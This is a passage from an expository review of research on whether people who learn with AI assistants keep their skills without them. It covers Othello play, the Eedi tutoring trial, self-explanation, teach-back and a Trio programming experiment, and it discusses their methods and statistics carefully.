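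Right after practice, the two AI groups had also judged eight more claims, the first four with the AI and the last four without. Accuracy fell from 88.6% to 69.2% in the answer-first group and from 92.1% to 64.3% in the evidence-first group. These drops of about 19 and 28 points may not be due only to losing the AI. Because the AI always came first, fatigue may have widened them and practice may have narrowed them. The researchers shuffled the claims so that neither half was systematically harder, but that doesn't control for fatigue or practice.

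The figures also do not show that evidence-first practice made people more reliant on the AI. Both groups followed the same order, so some of the order's effects might cancel out in a comparison, but a group that has to commit to a judgment on every claim may tire faster.

### Othello without the coach

Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, built their held-out variants from board games. In Othello, players place discs on an 8 by 8 board and flip any opposing discs trapped between their own. Games end with 64 discs on the board, so a player with more than 32 wins. The researchers gave people positions near the end of a game to finish against a computer that always played the best move.

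The three positions posed the same strategic problem. In each, players had to be careful around the squares diagonally next to the corners, where a disc can give the opponent a corner, and they could be tempted to take discs immediately and lose more later. The best first move was different each time, so remembering the earlier one would not help. This makes the positions good near variants. A computer can also calculate the best move in each, so the scoring is not open to dispute.

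In the first game, 111 people could consult GPT-5.5, which had access to the best next move and would give it on request. Another 100 played without AI. The AI group finished with 27.3 discs on average and the others with 21.5. Everyone then played the other two positions without AI, and the group that had used it earlier finished with 0.25 more discs per game than the others (d = 0.08). The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.58 fewer to 1.09 more.

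The large advantage during the assisted game had almost disappeared by the next game. The interval for the difference in that game runs from roughly −0.2 to +0.35 standard deviations. It barely includes a loss as large as the one in the Turkish exam, and a modest gain is quite possible. Even so, after playing alone, the AI group rated their own success higher than the others rated theirs.

Li and colleagues sorted participants' messages by type, including thinking aloud (such as naming a possible move and giving a reason) and asking for the solution. People who spent a larger share of their messages thinking aloud tended to do better alone, with a rank correlation of 0.36 on a scale from −1 to 1. Those who spent a larger share asking for the solution tended to do worse, with a correlation of −0.22. Participants who thought aloud in at least 40% of their messages beat the average of the group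 without AI by 1.78 discs per game.

People who asked for solutions did better during the assisted game. One participant asked where to play and then sent "now?" four times, all within 68 seconds. This person won the assisted game with 33 discs but averaged 24 alone. Another asked whether edge squares were usually better than middle ones, lost the assisted game with 19 discs, and averaged 36 alone, tied for the best result in the study. Li and colleagues picked these two as extreme cases, but across the whole group, people with higher assisted scores also tended to score lower alone.

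None of this shows that thinking aloud helps people learn, because participants chose how to talk to the assistant. Someone who finds the board interesting will probably say more about it and also learn more from it.

Li and colleagues tried to account for ability. Before the assistant appeared, they recorded whether each person's first move was the best one, how confident the person was in it, and how skilled they considered themselves. None of these measures was related to thinking aloud, and adjusting for them hardly changed the result. But the measures barely predicted performance even in the group without AI, so the adjustment cannot have removed much of the difference in ability.

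Another problem with the comparison is that the no-AI group must also have included people who would have thought aloud to an assistant if they had had one. A fair comparison would use only those people, but they cannot be identified, so the researchers compared the keenest AI users with the whole no-AI group. Part of the 1.78-disc difference may therefore be the gap between attentive and average players.

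Thinking aloud could plausibly help. When one participant explained a move, the explanation revealed a misunderstanding about how diagonals work, and the assistant corrected it. Li and colleagues also reworded real messages and sent them to the assistant again. Messages reworded as requests for the next move got more direct answers. This shows that wording affects the assistant's reply, but not that the reply affects what people can do later. To test that, researchers would need to tell a random half of participants to propose a move and a reason before each question, then compare how well the two halves play alone.

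### The next topic on Eedi

Google and Eedi, an online mathematics platform, ran a trial in five UK secondary schools and reported it in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025). The trial tested LearnLM, a model Google had trained for teaching, on 165 students aged 13 to 15 over seven weeks in May and June 2025. Eedi divides mathematics into short units of multiple-choice questions. When a student got the first question of a unit wrong, the platform offered help and then asked the same question again.

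The researchers randomly assigned 91 students to receive a written hint about their particular mistake, and 74 to chat with a tutor. In each tutoring session, the platform randomly chose either a human tutor or an AI, LearnLM. The trial tested LearnLM only under supervision. A human tutor checked every message it wrote and could change it before sending it, but approved about three quarters with trivial edits or none.

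| Share of students answering correctly | Written hint | Human tutor | LearnLM, supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question, second attempt | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Any later question in the unit | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| First question of the next unit | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

A student could get the same question right a second time by remembering the tutoring session, so the first row is weak evidence of understanding. The last row is closest to a held-out test, because students answered the first question of the next unit, on a new topic that built on the previous one, before getting any help. Tutoring's advantage over the written hints was much smaller there. Human tutors led by about 26 points on the repeated question and by 4.5 points on the new topic, while LearnLM's lead fell from about 28 points to 10.

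The trial's most striking claim is that LearnLM prepared students for the next topic better than human tutors did. The difference was 5.5 points, with a 95% credible interval from −1.4 to +12.4, meaning there is a 95% probability that the true difference lies in that range under the statistical model's assumptions. The researchers put the probability that LearnLM was better at 93.6% and call this a clear advantage. That overstates the result, because the interval includes zero and a small advantage for human tutors. The evidence that supervised LearnLM beat the written hints is much stronger.

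The measure is sensible and required no separate exam, because students were going to answer that question anyway. But it is an imprecise test of what a session taught. A student may already know the new topic, may understand the old one and still find the new one difficult, or may guess correctly from the four options. Random assignment stops these factors from favouring one kind of tutor, but they still make a real difference between tutors harder to detect.

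Choosing the tutor afresh each session lets the researchers compare human and AI help for the same students, but it mostly limits them to measuring the effect of one session. A student might have LearnLM one week and a person the next, so the trial cannot show what months with either would do. Some tutors said they had learned new ways of asking questions from LearnLM. If they used these in their own sessions, the real difference could be larger than the trial measured.

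### Questions that a right answer does not settle

Every test described so far takes place after people lose access to the assistant. In *Verification Learning Theory*, Trattner instead classifies the tasks people do while they still have it. A task is copyable if someone can complete it correctly just by repeating a correct verdict from the assistant. A task is check-requiring if people can answer it correctly only by applying the rule or guessing, even when the assistant's verdict is right.

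Suppose the assistant correctly says that the trial in trained athletes is insufficient evidence for the claim about the sports drink. A user who is then asked for their own verdict can copy the assistant's. Trattner's alternative is a "flip" question, which asks which of several changes to the trial would alter the correct verdict. The options are to run it in adults who don't exercise regularly, to run it in younger athletes, to make it last ten weeks instead of eight, or to measure performance in cycling instead of running. Only the first would change the verdict, and the user can't work that out from the word "insufficient" alone.

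Teachers have long used questions of this sort. The *Science Teaching Series* from California State University, Northridge, gives the example of asking students whether an artificial artery would have to be elastic, and why. Memorising that arteries are elastic gives a student little help in answering. In the spreadsheet, a user asked for the formula can copy it, but copying is much less help when the question is which cells would change if somebody deleted the first dollar sign.

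Whether a task requires a check depends on the assistant as well as the task. Trattner's assistant only gives verdicts, but a user with an ordinary chatbot could paste in the flip question and copy the answer. Flip questions are therefore most useful when the assistant does one narrow job, or when the user has to answer before asking for more help.

Trattner's larger claim is that people learn to judge evidence mainly by checking it themselves. If an assistant is always right, people have little reason to check it, so they may learn less from it than from one they believe to be fallible. When the task forces them to check, that belief should make no difference. He simulated this theory with 1,000 sets of assumptions. On copyable tasks, simulated users who believed their assistant was always right checked 16% of claims on average, and 90 days later they typically scored 5.8 points lower than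 those who had answered flip questions. Trattner makes clear that these figures follow from his assumptions and are not evidence about real people. An experiment to test the theory would have to compare both kinds of task and give everyone the same explanations afterwards.

### Letting people learn during the test

In *Rethinking Transfer* (1999), Bransford and Schwartz object to the way most researchers test transfer. In a typical study, people face a new problem without books, colleagues, feedback or a chance to revise their attempts. Bransford and Schwartz call this sequestered problem solving. Such tests detect only knowledge that people can apply directly and unaided, and miss knowledge that would help them quickly learn whatever else they need to solve the problem. Bransford and Schwartz propose testing preparation for future learning instead, by giving people something new to learn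 and seeing how well they learn it.

In slides for a talk, Schwartz gives the example of asking people at Harvard and at a high school what causes the seasons. Both groups might do badly from memory, but one would expect the Harvard group to learn more if each were given a day to find out. *Efficiency and Innovation in Transfer* describes a meeting at which several school superintendents were asked what they most wanted for their pupils, and agreed that it was the ability to "learn for themselves".

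The spreadsheet user could take such a test on conditional formatting, which colours cells according to a formula and relies on the same dollar signs. The tester would hand over a help page and ask the user to highlight every row with an overdue loan. Someone who understands why =$A2*B$1 works should need less time with the page than someone who only copied the formula, even if both would have failed without it.

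The objection applies to most of the evidence so far. The Turkish students and the Othello players worked alone, without feedback, and the people judging health claims had evidence cards but nothing to learn from as they went. We cannot tell from closed tests whether some of those who scored no better than their comparison group might have learned the next topic faster, or more slowly if the assistant had got them used to quick answers.

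This makes the test longer and messier. Researchers have to write learning materials that are new to every participant, and decide whether to score speed, the final result or the quality of the questions people ask. Fast readers will do well whatever they practised. A good help page may also teach everyone the topic from scratch, which would hide any difference in preparation. To find out whether practice made people better at using the page, researchers need to give it to a random half of each practice group and compare how much it helps each group. That requires four groups instead of two, and many more participants for the same precision.

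Platforms such as Eedi could avoid some of this burden. A student who misses the first question of a unit gets help and further attempts, so the platform already records how quickly students learn the next topic with help. The LearnLM trial's three main outcomes did not include this, but a future trial could count the attempts students need in the following unit and compare the counts by the kind of tutor students had before.

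## Asking people to explain what they learned

The tests described so far measure whether people get a problem right. A tester can also ask them to explain the method. It is quickest to ask whether they understood it, but people often say yes because they mistakenly believe they did.

### Why "did you understand?" is not enough

In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people think they can explain how things work in more detail than they can. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and rated how well they understood 48 things, such as zippers and can openers. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of them work, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation.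 Participants rated their understanding lower after trying to explain than before.

People overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. Mills and Keil (2004), in *Knowing the limits of one's understanding*, likewise describe adults as much more accurate about procedures than about explanations. This makes it hard to detect recipe-following by asking people whether they understand, because a recipe is a procedure. A spreadsheet user who has learned to lock both the letter and the number can truthfully say they understand how to stop a formula from shifting. They know the recipe, and they can't tell from the question that it was meant to cover anything more.

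Everyday language encourages this confusion. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone trying to pair a phone with a speaker who asks, "How does this work?" They want instructions, not an account of radio waves. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011), in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, argue that participants in the illusion experiments also misread the first rating question. If so, ratings fall partly because people realise what they were supposed to rate.

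A tester probably can't use the fall in a person's rating to find out what they don't understand, judging by the experiments that Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023) report in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*. In the second experiment, people rated their understanding of six devices, such as a zipper and a helicopter, on a seven-point scale. Some then explained one of the devices, while others copied out a description of a bedroom, and everyone rated all six again. Ratings of the device that people had explained fell from 3.47 to 3.11, but ratings of the other five also fell, from 3.47 to 3.03. Even those who copied out the description lowered their ratings, from 3.56 to 3.37. A fall may therefore reflect a general loss of confidence, and some of it happens without any explaining.

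An AI assistant may make self-ratings less accurate. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, a 2026 essay, suggests that people may feel they know whatever they could easily get from a search engine or an AI. This could plausibly affect users who rate their understanding with the chat still open, though the essay does not test it.

### Teach-back in hospitals

Doctors and nurses also can't rely on a nod to tell whether a patient has understood. Many use teach-back, which means asking patients to explain in their own words what they have just heard. *Utilizing the "teach-back" method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making* describes the steps and notes that practice varies because the method has no standard definition.

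Suppose a patient is going home with an antibiotic to take twice a day for seven days. The clinician gives the instructions, then says that the next question is a check on how clearly the clinician explained them. This is meant to make the patient feel less ashamed of not having understood. The clinician then asks the patient what they will do at home. If the patient says once a day, the clinician explains again in a way that suits the patient better and asks again, until the patient gets it right.

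The evidence that asking people to explain what they learned improves their knowledge is mixed. *The effectiveness of the teach-back method on adherence*, a systematic review, covered 12 studies, four of which found that patients who received teach-back knew more about their disease. One found that people with type 2 diabetes kept to their medication and diet better (p < 0.001), and two found that patients became more confident in managing their condition. The studies differed too much for the reviewers to pool their results.

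Later reviews differ on how consistently teach-back improves knowledge. *Use of the Teach-Back Method in Adults with Cardiovascular Disease* lists knowledge among the outcomes that improved most consistently. But *Teach-Back-Based Interventions for Parents and Caregivers in Pediatric Healthcare* cites a recent meta-analysis of adult patients and their carers that found no consistent effect on knowledge. The evidence for the effects it did find was of low or very low certainty.

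All of these reviews assess teach-back as a way of teaching. When used to test understanding, it usually checks only whether the patient can recall instructions. A patient who answers "one in the morning, one at night, for a week" passes, but may not know why they should finish the course or what to do if they miss a tablet. For one short prescription, recall may be all the clinician needs to check.

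To test more than a patient's recall, a clinician has to ask a question that the earlier instructions didn't answer, such as what the patient would do after forgetting the morning tablet. The same applies to someone who has used an AI assistant. If the assistant said that a dollar sign before the letter in a spreadsheet cell reference fixes the column, the user can repeat that explanation without being able to apply it, just as they can copy a formula without understanding it.

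### Explaining each step to oneself

Research on self-explanation, a person's own account of why each step holds, began with students who had to supply reasons their textbook left out. *Self-Explanations* (Chi, Bassok and colleagues, 1989) followed eight people who had never taken college physics as they learned Newtonian mechanics from a textbook. They spent 8 to 29 hours on the study over several weeks, and had to master three background chapters before starting the one on forces.

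The researchers asked the students to explain what they understood after each line of three of the worked examples in that chapter. In one example, a block hangs from strings that meet at a knot, and the solution begins by treating the knot as the body, without explaining why. Students can copy the later steps without knowing the reason, but to understand it they have to work out that all three strings pull on the knot and that their forces must cancel because the knot isn't moving.

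The four students who did best on the later problems averaged 82% and had given 15.3 explanations per example. The other four averaged 46% and had given 2.8. But students who were better at physics may have had more to say, just as the Othello players who thought aloud to their assistant may have been keener from the start. With only four students in each group, one unusual student could also have shifted the averages a lot.

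Chi and colleagues argued that even solving a problem very different from those studied reveals little about what a person understands, so they listened to explanations as well as marking answers. An explanation can show whether the person knows when a step applies, what it does, which goal it serves, and which principle lies behind it.

To test whether explaining causes learning, researchers have to prompt explanations from people who might not otherwise give them. In *Eliciting Self-Explanations Improves Understanding*, Chi, de Leeuw and colleagues (1994) gave 24 eighth-grade students a 101-sentence passage on the human circulatory system. Fourteen students explained what they understood after each sentence. The other ten read the passage twice, so that both groups spent roughly the same time on it.

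The passage gave the function of only 11 of the system's 22 components, and it described the valves in veins without saying why the pulmonary vein has none, so students had plenty to explain. They took tests before and after reading. Some questions tested facts stated outright in the passage, while others required students to combine sentences or work out something new.

The students who explained improved more than those who read the passage twice. All the students who produced the most explanations ended up with a correct model of the circulatory system, but many of those who explained less or had no prompts did not. The first finding matters more, because the second again compares people who chose how much to say. With only 24 students, the study suggests that prompting helps but can't show precisely how much.

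Chi and colleagues also mention a review of 19 studies of pupils learning mathematics and computing in small groups. Pupils who gave elaborate explanations tended to achieve more, but receiving elaborate explanations was mostly unrelated to achievement. Pupils who already know the material will do more of the explaining, so this may be weak evidence that explaining causes higher achievement. The finding is still relevant to AI assistants, because people who ask them for help nearly always receive explanations rather than give them.

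### When the test teaches

If explaining helps people learn, asking for an explanation changes the understanding the tester wants to measure, an effect called probe reactivity. A researcher who asks people to explain the dollar signs before giving them the loan table cannot tell how many would have managed the table without that prompt.

Asking everyone the same question does not solve the problem, because the question may help one group more than another. Take these invented scores on a later test of new problems:

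| | Not asked to explain | Asked to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Practised with AI | 50% | 62% |
| Practised alone | 60% | 64% |

Asking people to explain what they learned adds 4 points to the scores of those who practised alone, because they have already done much of the thinking. It adds 12 points to the scores of the AI group, who had skipped that thinking. A researcher who asked everyone to explain would therefore find a gap of 2 points instead of 10, and might conclude that the assistant did almost no harm.

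Asking people to explain what they learned could also bias some scores downward. *Eliciting explanations* (2016) cites a growing number of studies in which prompts for self-explanation improved some aspects of learning and reduced others.

Researchers can address this problem by choosing at random who is asked to explain, just as Trattner proposes choosing at random who takes his extra test with the assistant. Half of each practice group explains, everyone takes the same final test, and researchers estimate the transfer effect from those who didn't explain. They can then compare the two halves to see how much being asked to explain changed scores on the final test.

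Researchers can use fewer participants if they ask for explanations after the final test. Explaining then can't affect the test scores, but people may work out the reason while they solve the problems, which would change their explanations. This approach also fails if the researchers test everyone again a week later, because everyone will have explained by then.

Explaining is hard work, and some people quit when asked to do it. The third experiment by Meyers and colleagues ended with 119 people in the explanation group and 145 in the group that copied text. The researchers acknowledge that this imbalance suggests selective drop-out. If the people who leave are those who understood least, the results will overstate how well the whole group understood.

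### Three answers about dollar signs

Free explanations need scoring, and a tester has to decide in advance what earns a point. The spreadsheet user's formula was =$A2*B$1. Suppose the tester asks, "Why are the dollar signs before the A and before the 1, and nowhere else? Describe a change to the table that would let you remove one of them." Three users reply:

- **Ana:** "You put one before the A and one before the 1, then copy the formula across and down. If you take one out it goes wrong."
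- **Ben:** "When I copy across, the formula has to keep using column A, so the A is locked. The 2 isn't, because each row needs its own number. For the top numbers it's the other way round. I don't think you could remove either."
- **Cleo:** "The A is locked so that it doesn't move when I copy across, and the 1 so that it doesn't move when I copy down. The 2 and the B have to move, to pick up each row's and column's own number. If the table had only one column of answers, I'd never copy across, so I could leave out the dollar sign before the A."

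A simple rubric can draw on what Chi and colleagues hoped to find in explanations. It gives one point for saying what a dollar sign does when the formula moves, one for connecting that to what this table needs, and one for correctly predicting what a new layout would allow.

| | What the sign does | Why this table needs it | New layout | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
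| Cleo | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Ana repeats the step. She is right that the table goes wrong if she removes a sign, but she could have found that out by trying it. Ben gives the reason that applies to this table. Cleo also knows when that reason stops applying, which the boy with the triangles and Benny with his decimals did not know. Cleo's prediction is the hardest part to copy from the assistant, unless the assistant had already discussed a table with one column.

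The second half of the question matters because it asks for a prediction. If the tester had asked only why the dollar signs were there, Cleo might well have stopped where Ben did, and under a rubric with a point for prediction, Ben would have lost that point without being asked to predict anything. Ana's score is also uncertain, because some people give short answers when they think that is all the tester wants. In an oral examination, the examiner could ask her what exactly goes wrong, and her reply might earn two points. However, examiners may prompt some people more helpfully than others.

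### Two kinds of question about the same program

Multiple-choice questions avoid most of these difficulties, but they may lead to a very different estimate of how much people understand. Bernstein, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Value of Diverse LLM Explanations in Introductory Programming*, gave both kinds of question to 971 first-year engineering students. The students read two short recursive programs, in which a function solves a problem by calling itself on a smaller version of it. The first program summed a list of numbers by adding the last number to the sum of the others.

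Three explanations written by GPT-4o accompanied each program. Some students, chosen at random, saw three general explanations. Others saw a diverse set, with one explanation of what the code does, one of the concept behind it, and one of its goal. After each program, students answered a multiple-choice question and an open one. These are the percentages who answered correctly:

| Program | Multiple choice, diverse | Multiple choice, general | Open, diverse | Open, general |
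|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum a list | 89% | 88% | 48% | 40% |
| Randomise a string | 90% | 95% | 66% | 58% |
| Count a character | 92% | 94% | 70% | 62% |

The open answers suggest that more than half of the students did not understand the first program, whereas a researcher with only the multiple-choice answers would have concluded that nearly everyone understood. The open-answer figures slightly overstate understanding because they leave out 186 students whose open answers were too incomplete to analyse. Counting those students as wrong would lower the two rates for the first program to about 38% and 33%.

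The two formats asked about different things, so the gap between them can't be read as the share of students who were bluffing. For the first program, the multiple-choice question was about the role of the recursive step, which the explanations had just described. The open question asked students to compare recursion with a loop, which the explanations did not mention. A student could answer the first by recognising what they had read, or by guessing, but had to go beyond the text to answer the second. The markers also wanted complete answers, and a more lenient rubric would have passed more students. To isolate the effect of the format, researchers would have to ask the same question both ways and randomly assign each student one version.

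Bernstein and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether diverse explanations worked better. Students who saw them scored about 8 points higher on every open question, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.095). The study had no group without explanations and did not measure what students already knew about recursion, so it can't show how much either set of explanations taught them.

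*A Systematic Literature Review of the Use of GenAI Assistants* (Qiao, Shihab and Hundhausen, 2025) describes other experiments that tested understanding of code by asking programmers to summarise it, suggest a better name for a function, or find and fix defects. Some experiments had programmers rate their own comprehension. The review also cites a study in which AI assistants significantly shortened programming tasks but did not improve students' understanding of the code.

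### Who marks the answers

Two people marking the same explanation may disagree. Researchers usually report their agreement as kappa, which allows for the agreement that would occur by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The markers in the recursion study reached 0.75 on a version of kappa for more than two markers, then divided the remaining answers among themselves. If half of the answers are correct, two markers would agree on 50% of them by chance, so a kappa of 0.75 corresponds to agreeing on about 88% and disagreeing on one in eight.

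If those disagreements come from random slips, they make real differences between groups look smaller. Each marker would misjudge about 1 answer in 15, which would shrink a true difference of 9 points to just under 8. Slips that favour one group are worse because they can create a difference where there is none, so markers should not know which group an answer came from.

High agreement does not show that the marks are right, because markers may share a bias, most obviously a preference for people who write well. A fourth spreadsheet user might answer, "The dollar signs create mixed references, which anchor the appropriate dimension of each operand and preserve the integrity of the table." A fifth might write, "The A can't slide sideways but the 2 has to go down with the rows. Other one's the opposite." The fourth user never says which part is locked or why, so that answer should score 0.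 The fifth answer is clumsy but earns 2 points.

A hurried marker could easily reverse those scores. Cruz and Lombrozo ran nine experiments with 6,698 people to study when jargon makes a scientific explanation more satisfying despite making it harder to understand (*How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*). Their participants were laypeople judging explanations they hoped to learn from, so trained markers with a rubric may be less swayed by jargon.

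Random assignment balances the groups' verbal skills before practice, but those skills can become unequal during practice. People who spend half an hour reading an assistant's polished explanations may pick up terms such as "mixed reference" without grasping them. Their answers would then sound better than those of people who practised alone. A tester can reduce this advantage by asking for answers that need few words, such as the number that will appear in cell D5, or a name for a function.

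Explanations carry information that other scores miss. Modrek and Lombrozo had 127 fifth- and sixth-graders complete a task about cause and effect and rated the quality of their explanations. These ratings predicted later standardised test scores even after the researchers controlled for earlier scores. The ratings are therefore less likely to have merely identified children who were already good at school, although motivation or improving language skills could still explain part of the link.

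Developers of educational tools would like language models to do the marking because human markers are slow and expensive. Qiao and colleagues note that teachers increasingly use generative AI to assess how well students understand code. Before relying on a model to mark answers, researchers should have people score a random sample without seeing the model's marks, then compare the two sets of marks. They should do this separately for people who practised with AI and people who practised alone. If the model gives higher marks to phrasing like its own, its marks could match the human marks well overall and still favour the AI group, who may have learned to write like an assistant.

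### Doing without explaining

Some people can do something well but can't explain it. Most native speakers of English put adjectives in the right order but could not state the rule. A spreadsheet user may have learned where to put the dollar signs from years of watching formulas go wrong, and still give an answer like Ana's when asked to explain it.

If someone solves several held-out variants, a low score on their explanation is weak evidence that they lack understanding, especially if some of the variants look like the practised problem but need a different formula. They can adapt the method, and may only lack the words to explain it. The explanation should count for more when the job involves teaching others or justifying a decision. A good explanation followed by failure on the variants suggests that the person was reciting, or that they understood the idea but did not see that it applied.

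Wrong explanations are often the most useful because they can reveal the rule behind a mistake, which a failed problem alone doesn't show. Benny explained his rules for decimals clearly enough that anyone could predict which sums he would get wrong next.

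## Finding errors after learning a programming library

Anyone who supervises an assistant has to notice when its work is wrong and explain why. An error-detection test measures this ability directly, unlike the tests described so far, which give only indirect evidence of it.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested software developers in a randomised experiment. Some questions asked them to find and diagnose errors in code, and the developers who had learned with an AI assistant seem to have fallen furthest behind on these debugging questions.

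### Two tasks in Trio

The study came out of a fellowship programme run by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The researchers paid 52 developers a flat $150 each. All had written code in Python, a programming language, for over a year and had tried AI coding assistants, but none had used Trio. Trio is a library, meaning ready-made code that programmers call from their own programs. It supports asynchronous programming, which lets a program do several things at once, such as wait for replies from five websites.

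After a short warm-up without AI, everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks. In the first, they wrote a timer that printed each second while other parts of the program ran. In the second, they fetched records and handled any missing ones. Both tasks came with starter code and a brief explanation of the Trio concepts involved.

All the developers had web search and the instructions, and a random half also had a chat assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could see their code and write a complete, correct solution on request. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz, worth 27 points, without AI. Some questions were about concepts, such as what happens to a parent task when a child task fails. In others, they had to read code and work out when each task would start and finish, or find the fault in a short piece of code. Shen and Tamkin left out code writing because syntax errors are easy to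 fix with a web search or an AI query.

Participants knew a quiz would follow, according to Anthropic's summary of the study, but the researchers also told them to work as fast as they could.

### A gap of 15 or 17 points

The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.391). Everyone in that group completed both tasks, while four people without AI ran out of time. The AI group did worse on the quiz, with an effect size of 0.738 (p = 0.010).

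The two published versions of that gap don't quite match. Shen and Tamkin report it as 4.15 points out of 27 and call it 17%, but 4.15 is 15.4% of 27. Anthropic's summary gives average scores of 50% and 67%, which are 17 percentage points apart. A chart description in the same summary gives the second score as about 65%, which fits the 4.15 points better.

The Turkish students scored 17% lower relative to the other group's score. The developers scored 15 to 17 points lower out of 100, which is about a quarter of the other group's score.

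It is also much less certain. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published results, runs from about 1 to 7 of the 27 points. With 26 people in each group, a difference needed an effect size of about 0.56 to be statistically significant. If the true effect were 0.2, as in Turkey, a study of this size would usually miss it, and any significant loss it did find would be overstated by a factor of almost three or more. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the developers learned less with AI than it is of the size of the difference.

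The groups also differed slightly by chance. Six people in the group without AI got full marks on a five-question quiz about asynchronous programming that everyone took beforehand, compared with three in the AI group. The AI group was faster in the warm-up, and adjusting for warm-up time barely changed the result (d = 0.725). Differences in prior knowledge could still explain a little of the gap.

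Unlike the Turkish students, the developers in the AI group reported learning less than the others. But they gave these ratings after the quiz, which may have shown them what they didn't know. One wrote that using the assistant had made them "lazy" and that they had read the introduction to Trio less closely than they otherwise would have.

### Making the quiz

Shen and Tamkin ran four pilot studies and tried five versions of the quiz before the main experiment.

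| Pilot | People | What went wrong | What changed next |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 39 | 35% of the group without AI used it anyway | Stricter warnings |
| B | 107 | About 25% still used it | A different recruitment platform, with screen recording |
| C | 20 | People found answers in other quiz questions | Questions split across pages, and two tasks instead of five |
| D | 20 | Only 60% of the group without AI finished, often because of basic Python syntax | Syntax hints |

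Rule-breaking on this scale can hide a real effect. If the true gap is 15 points, and three in ten people in the comparison group secretly use AI and learn as little as the AI group, the measured gap falls to 10.5 points. If people also use AI during the quiz, the gap may disappear. Excluding those who get caught would reintroduce self-selection. Any online withdrawal test has this weakness if the researchers can't see participants' screens.

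The researchers also checked the individual questions, or items, drawing on item response theory. This theory treats the chance of a right answer as depending on the person's ability and on the question. A common version is:

chance of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the person's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates stronger people from weaker ones. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. When ability is one unit above difficulty, the chance is 82% if a is 1.5 but only 57% if a is 0.3, so a question with the lower value adds little except noise to the score.

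Shen and Tamkin describe simpler checks than fitting this equation. They made sure that people who did well on each question tended to do well on the whole quiz, and that no question was much too easy or too hard. They also looked for local item dependence, which occurs when the answer to one question helps with another.

Screen recordings from pilot C showed people scrolling back and forth to compare questions. In a spreadsheet quiz, this could give away an answer if question 2 asked what a dollar sign before the column letter does and question 9 mentioned that $A2 always stays in column A. Someone who noticed would get question 2 right without having learned anything from the practice, so the quiz would partly measure test-taking skill.

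In pilot D, the AI group scored far lower on the quiz, with an effect size of 1.7. Shen and Tamkin expected this to shrink, as pilot results often do, so they planned the main study around half of it, 0.85. The main study found an effect of 0.738. Chance may explain the whole drop, because with only 20 people in the pilot, the interval around 1.7 runs from roughly 0.7 to 2.7. The task had also changed, since participants in the main study had the syntax hints. A researcher who planned around 1.7 might have recruited only 14 people, far too few to detect an effect of 0.738.

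### Why mistakes may teach debugging

The gap between the groups with and without AI was largest on debugging questions and smallest on code reading. Shen and Tamkin label this analysis exploratory because it was not in their preregistered plan. Dividing 14 questions into three kinds also leaves only a few of each, so the order could easily change in another sample. One person in the group without AI wrote that they ran out of time on the debugging questions, so speed also affected those scores.

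A plausible reason for the pattern is that developers with AI encountered fewer errors. The typical AI user encountered one error during the two tasks, compared with three for the typical developer without AI. Twelve people finished both tasks without any errors, and ten of them had AI.

Some of the errors were typing slips, but others forced people to learn how Trio works. Suppose a developer has written a function called fetch and wants Trio to run it alongside other tasks. The correct line is nursery.start_soon(fetch), which passes the function to Trio. Many beginners would write nursery.start_soon(fetch()). In asynchronous Python, the extra brackets create a coroutine, a job that has yet to be run. Trio needs the function itself, so the program stops with an error.

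Leaving out `await` causes a related problem. `await trio.sleep(1)` makes a task pause for a second, but `trio.sleep(1)` alone creates a coroutine that nothing runs. The task doesn't pause, and Python warns that the coroutine was never awaited. The quiz covered the difference between a function and the coroutine it creates, which a developer has to work out to fix either mistake but not to paste in working code.

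Encountering errors is probably not enough for someone to learn a library. A critical blog post, *Reviewing "How AI Impacts Skill Formation"* (2026), points out that the people who kept asking the assistant to fix or check their code had the lowest quiz scores, although they spent the longest on the tasks and encountered many errors. Errors could still explain the learning if people learn from finding the cause themselves. Seven AI users who asked only conceptual questions also encountered many errors, but they resolved them alone and scored much higher.

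However, the experiment did not randomise the errors participants encountered. People working without AI also spent more time writing code and perhaps read the instructions more closely, so the results can't show that errors caused the difference between the groups. To test that, researchers could give everyone the same working solution, then randomly assign half of them to repair a broken copy without help.

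Some teachers already plant bugs in code for students to find. In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026), students worked with AI-generated code that contained planted bugs. About 52% agreed that the bugs were easy to find and fix, and many listed debugging among the things they had learned. These are self-reports, so they don't show that the exercise improved students' debugging.

### Six ways of using the assistant

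Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six patterns.

| How people used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average minutes on tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only conceptual questions | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
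| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Had it debug or check their code repeatedly | 4 | 24% | 31 |

The patterns cover 24 of the 26 AI users. The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 69%, about the same as the average for people without AI, and the 12 in the last three averaged about 33%. These scores don't establish that the assistant does no harm if people use it properly.

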